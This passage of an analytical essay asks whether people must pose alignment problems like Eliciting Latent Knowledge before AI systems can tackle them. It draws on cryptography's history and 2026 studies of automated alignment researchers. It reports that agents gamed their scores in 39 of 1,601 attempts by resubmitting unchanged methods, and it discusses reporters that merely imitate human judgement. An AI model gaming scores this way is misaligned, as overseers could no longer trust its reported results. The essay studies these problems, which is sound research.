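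An AI system could misstate the problem. Suppose it proposes this goal: "The model must correctly answer every question that people can check with the best AI help available." This sounds like ELK and would be much easier to test. But a reporter that reproduces the best available human judgement would meet the goal, and that is the failure ELK was meant to rule out. Someone who had worked through the failures of amplification would probably notice the error within minutes, but a newcomer might accept the goal and assign a thousand agents to it.

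This is a good argument for having experienced people examine any problem statement before a large research effort depends on it, but a weaker one for having them write it. Carlsmith himself is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems able to do the conceptual work without first making major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first doing a great deal of physics. He hopes automated experiments would show how to check such work. One would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. The flawed version of ELK above could be used in that experiment.

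He also points out that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, which makes training harder. This is a more practical reason for people to pose some problems early. The ELK report, its superseded drafts and the judged contest entries are a rare worked example of how a problem was developed, including the mistakes. Developers could use it to train or test a system.

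### The case against

Even if people must pose such problems, Christiano's *My research methodology* gives a reason to doubt that they must finish a precise statement before any AI system starts work. Christiano knew that his problem was imprecise, but he suspected that full precision was not what made theoretical problems solvable. He felt that he was groping towards some precise problem, and that this was enough to make progress.

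Later events mostly support him on the narrow point. The formal version by Friedl and colleagues came four and a half years after the report of December 2021. In the meantime, researchers worked from an informal statement a few pages long, which AI systems could also have used. But nobody solved the problem in those years, so the lack of precision may have held researchers back.

People can also pose a problem badly. Christiano and his co-authors expected many of the questions in alignment theory to turn out "subtly mis-posed", and they rewrote their own problem several times in 2021. If people had given AI systems the May 2021 draft as a fixed problem, the systems would have worked on a version of the failure that the researchers had dropped by December.

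People and AI systems might do better by revising a problem statement together. Carlsmith finds current systems decent at philosophy, better than most clever undergraduates, and useful partners for thinking through conceptual questions. He adds that conceptual work could in one way be easier to automate than experimental work, because nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish. Much of the revision in 2021 came about when someone pointed out an ambiguity and Christiano changed the target. An AI system could raise such objections in minutes, and many are easy to check once raised.

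A person would still have to reject a problem statement that sounds right but describes the wrong problem. In ELK's history, that ability seems to have come slowly and mainly from failure, as Christiano's years of work on amplification suggest. But most contestants in 2022 understood the finished problem from reading about it, and that was enough for them to use the statement. The contest could not test whether reading would also have been enough for them to choose that statement over its rivals.

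### What happened in cryptography

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives modern cryptography as an example of a field that began with vague stories. He says its early researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into definitions.

People did not need a definition of secrecy to see a flaw in one scheme for encrypting playing cards. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman described how two people could play poker by telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton pointed out that the encryption left one arithmetical property of each card's number unchanged, so a cheat could tell which of two groups a card belonged to, even though he could not read it.

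Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it, could leak in a similar way. Suppose a client sends her broker either "buy" or "sell". If the same word always produces the same encrypted string, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the client's message.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali turned such stories into a definition in their 1982 paper on probabilistic encryption. They called a scheme semantically secure if the encrypted message gives practically no help in working out anything about the original. Let m be the message, E(m) its encrypted form and f(m) any fact about it. For every efficient attacker A who sees E(m), there must be an efficient guesser G who does not see it and does almost as well:

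Pr[A(E(m)) = f(m)] ≤ Pr[G = f(m)] + ε

Here ε becomes negligible as the key gets longer. If 70% of the client's messages say "buy", the eavesdropper should be right only about 70% of the time. If a public-key scheme always encrypts a word in the same way, she can encrypt both words herself, compare the results with the client's message, and be right every time, so no such scheme can meet the definition. Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that meets it by adding fresh randomness to each encryption, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is as hard as it looks.

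In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them to his friend and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were really the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would have a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man is convinced that the colours differ. But he could have written the record of questions and correct answers himself, because he knew when he had swapped the balls, so he hasn't learned which one is red. The formal definition likewise requires a procedure that can produce a convincing record of the conversation without the secret.

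Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, six years before semantic security was defined. Friedl and colleagues published their formal version of ELK six years after Christiano described inaccessible information in June 2020, so ELK has not been slow by that count. But cryptography had an earlier starting point. In 1949, Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the condition that an encrypted message leaves the probability of every possible original unchanged. Goldwasser and Micali could adapt his idea to attackers with limited computing power, while nobody working on ELK had an accepted definition to adapt.

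The likeness is weakest when it comes to knowledge. Cryptographers eventually defined what it means for a machine to know a secret, and Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich gave an influential version in 1992. Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure with access to the machine can extract it. This definition works in cryptography because anyone can recognize the secret once it is extracted. If the secret is the two factors of a large number, a sceptic can check them by multiplying. ELK seems to need a similar definition, but when a procedure extracts "the girder is sound" from a bridge adviser, the county has no such check. It can't tell whether it has obtained the adviser's belief or a prediction of what an engineer would say.

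Lipton's attack was also one that a player could carry out, whereas the breaker's best cases against ELK involve AI systems that nobody has built and sometimes undiscovered physics. Christiano acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science moves through the informal stage quickly. He attributes this partly to the field's taste for problems that are easy to formalize, and notes that very few people work on alignment in his way. He also observes that cryptographers still return to telling stories when they need a new notion of security. In 1990, for instance, Moni Naor and Moti Yung dealt with attackers who can first get other messages decrypted, a danger that semantic security did not cover.

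People did all this work, so the history of cryptography doesn't show whether a machine could have. It does support Christiano's claim that a field can make real progress before anyone defines its central term. It gives less reason to trust AI systems to supply the definition, because cryptographers could test a proposed definition against attacks they already knew how to carry out.

### Agents with a score to improve

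The strongest recent evidence of AI systems doing alignment research comes from problems that people had prepared in detail. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and then tried again.

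The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each behaviour. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does poorly on any one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 60% and 10% of three gaps, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 0.36. If it closes none of the last gap, its score is zero.

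The agents improved all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, their leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

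Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' figures was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Another comparison in the study, between 30 agent runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, is more relevant to what people must supply. The two groups did about equally well, so human advice about methods had no measurable benefit.

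People had, however, chosen the ten behaviours, built the benchmarks and decided how to combine the scores. These choices mattered because when agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The researchers also caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance.

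Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the measures, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They contrast their task with ones that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. Anthropic's blog titled the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's own title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower wording is more accurate, because people had already characterized deception but nobody has managed to do this for latent knowledge.

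*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes closer to ELK's subject. Its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who oversee an AI that knows more than they do. But here too the agents started from a question with a score attached, in this case the strong model's measured performance. People had already posed the problem by replacing the human overseer with a weak model to make success measurable.

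### Open questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent questions that people had posed, but no score to work toward. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables has learned to handle. The agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

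Reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tested a few signals inside its model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example".

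The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. These reviewers never accepted a draft, in up to fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than reconsidering their approach. A breaker's counterexamples are of little use if the builder only adds caveats in response. In the history of ELK, by contrast, Christiano changed the question he was working on when he found a convincing story against amplification.

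This evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings, and they plan further tests with newer models. They can't say whether the AI reviewers recognized poor work or would have rejected anything. Still, the agents had trouble deciding what would count as an answer even after experts had posed the question, and posing it themselves would have required more of the same judgement.

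### Mathematics, where the problems are already precise

AI systems have made the most progress on open problems that are stated unambiguously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from 2026, each of which solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computation in total. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model later translated them into a formal language.

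Mathematicians had posed the problems, in some cases decades earlier. Paul Erdős alone left hundreds. Quanta Magazine describes how a mathematician named van Doorn returned in late 2025 to one that Erdős had posed in 1981, about sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. The question fits in a sentence, and neither a person nor a machine needs Erdős to explain it. The contestants' misreadings showed that ELK still needs explanation from the people who posed it.

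Solutions can be hard to check even when the problem is precise. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. A formal proof removes most of that difficulty because a computer can check each step, but this check doesn't show that the theorem was worth proving or that it expresses what somebody cared about.

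Terence Tao expects a similar division of work in mathematics. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Willison (2026) quotes, he foresees large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. His forecast leaves open whether people will keep the creative parts because they are better at them or because they enjoy them.

### Machines that propose problems

None of these studies asked an AI system to pose the problem. Researchers prefer predefined problems partly because they can grade the results, so the lack of successes at posing problems is not evidence that AI systems can't pose them.

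Computers have long proposed concepts and conjectures. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM, which began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, combined them and kept whatever its rules rated as interesting. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of them, that in any connected graph the average distance between points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no links between them.

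So people do not have to be the first to write down a useful problem. But both programs worked in a domain that was already formal, and both relied on their programmers' rules for what was worth keeping. A conjecture about graphs can also be interesting for its own sake, whereas a statement of ELK has to capture a danger outside the mathematics. A program with Graffiti's rules could not have checked whether a statement did so.

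Chen and colleagues give a small modern example of the same division. In two extra runs, their agents could proceed only with methods that an AI judge rated as new. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In wider tests of behaviour, the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Novelty is fairly easy to ask for, but it was a poor guide to which method would do well in the wider tests.

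Their plans for future work move closer to having AI systems pose problems. They suggest training a model on the history of AI systems to forecast what kinds of misbehaviour the next generation will show, using only information from before that generation's release. Another tool would build a test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. The forecasting model would propose problems to worry about, and later events could show whether it was right. ELK would be a hard case for this model because people might never observe the failure.

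### One case and no comparison

The history of ELK can't show whether people had to pose the problem before AI systems could work on it. No AI system of 2021 could have attempted to pose it, so nobody tested that alternative. Christiano and his co-authors also wrote most of the record, and they naturally described the failures that led to progress. People have presumably posed many other alignment problems after years of effort and then dropped them, and a fair test would need to count those too. Since nobody has solved ELK, it also isn't certain that this was the right problem to pose.

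Asking a current AI system to derive ELK from Christiano's earlier posts would prove little, because its training data almost certainly included the report. For other fields, Carlsmith suggests training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing whether it can reproduce later results. A similar test for ELK could take a model whose training data ended in mid-2021, give it the work on amplification and imitative generalization, and ask it to propose the next problem. Training the model would be expensive, and the test would still cover only one case.

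The method of Kirgis and colleagues would take less work to adapt. Researchers who had just posed a new problem but not yet published it could give the failed proposals they had started from to an AI system and to people new to the field. They would then judge all the problem statements without knowing who had written which. They could mix in some flawed statements of the kind that a human simulator would satisfy, to test how reliably they notice the flaws. Twenty such problems would provide more evidence about whether people must pose problems first than any further study of ELK could.
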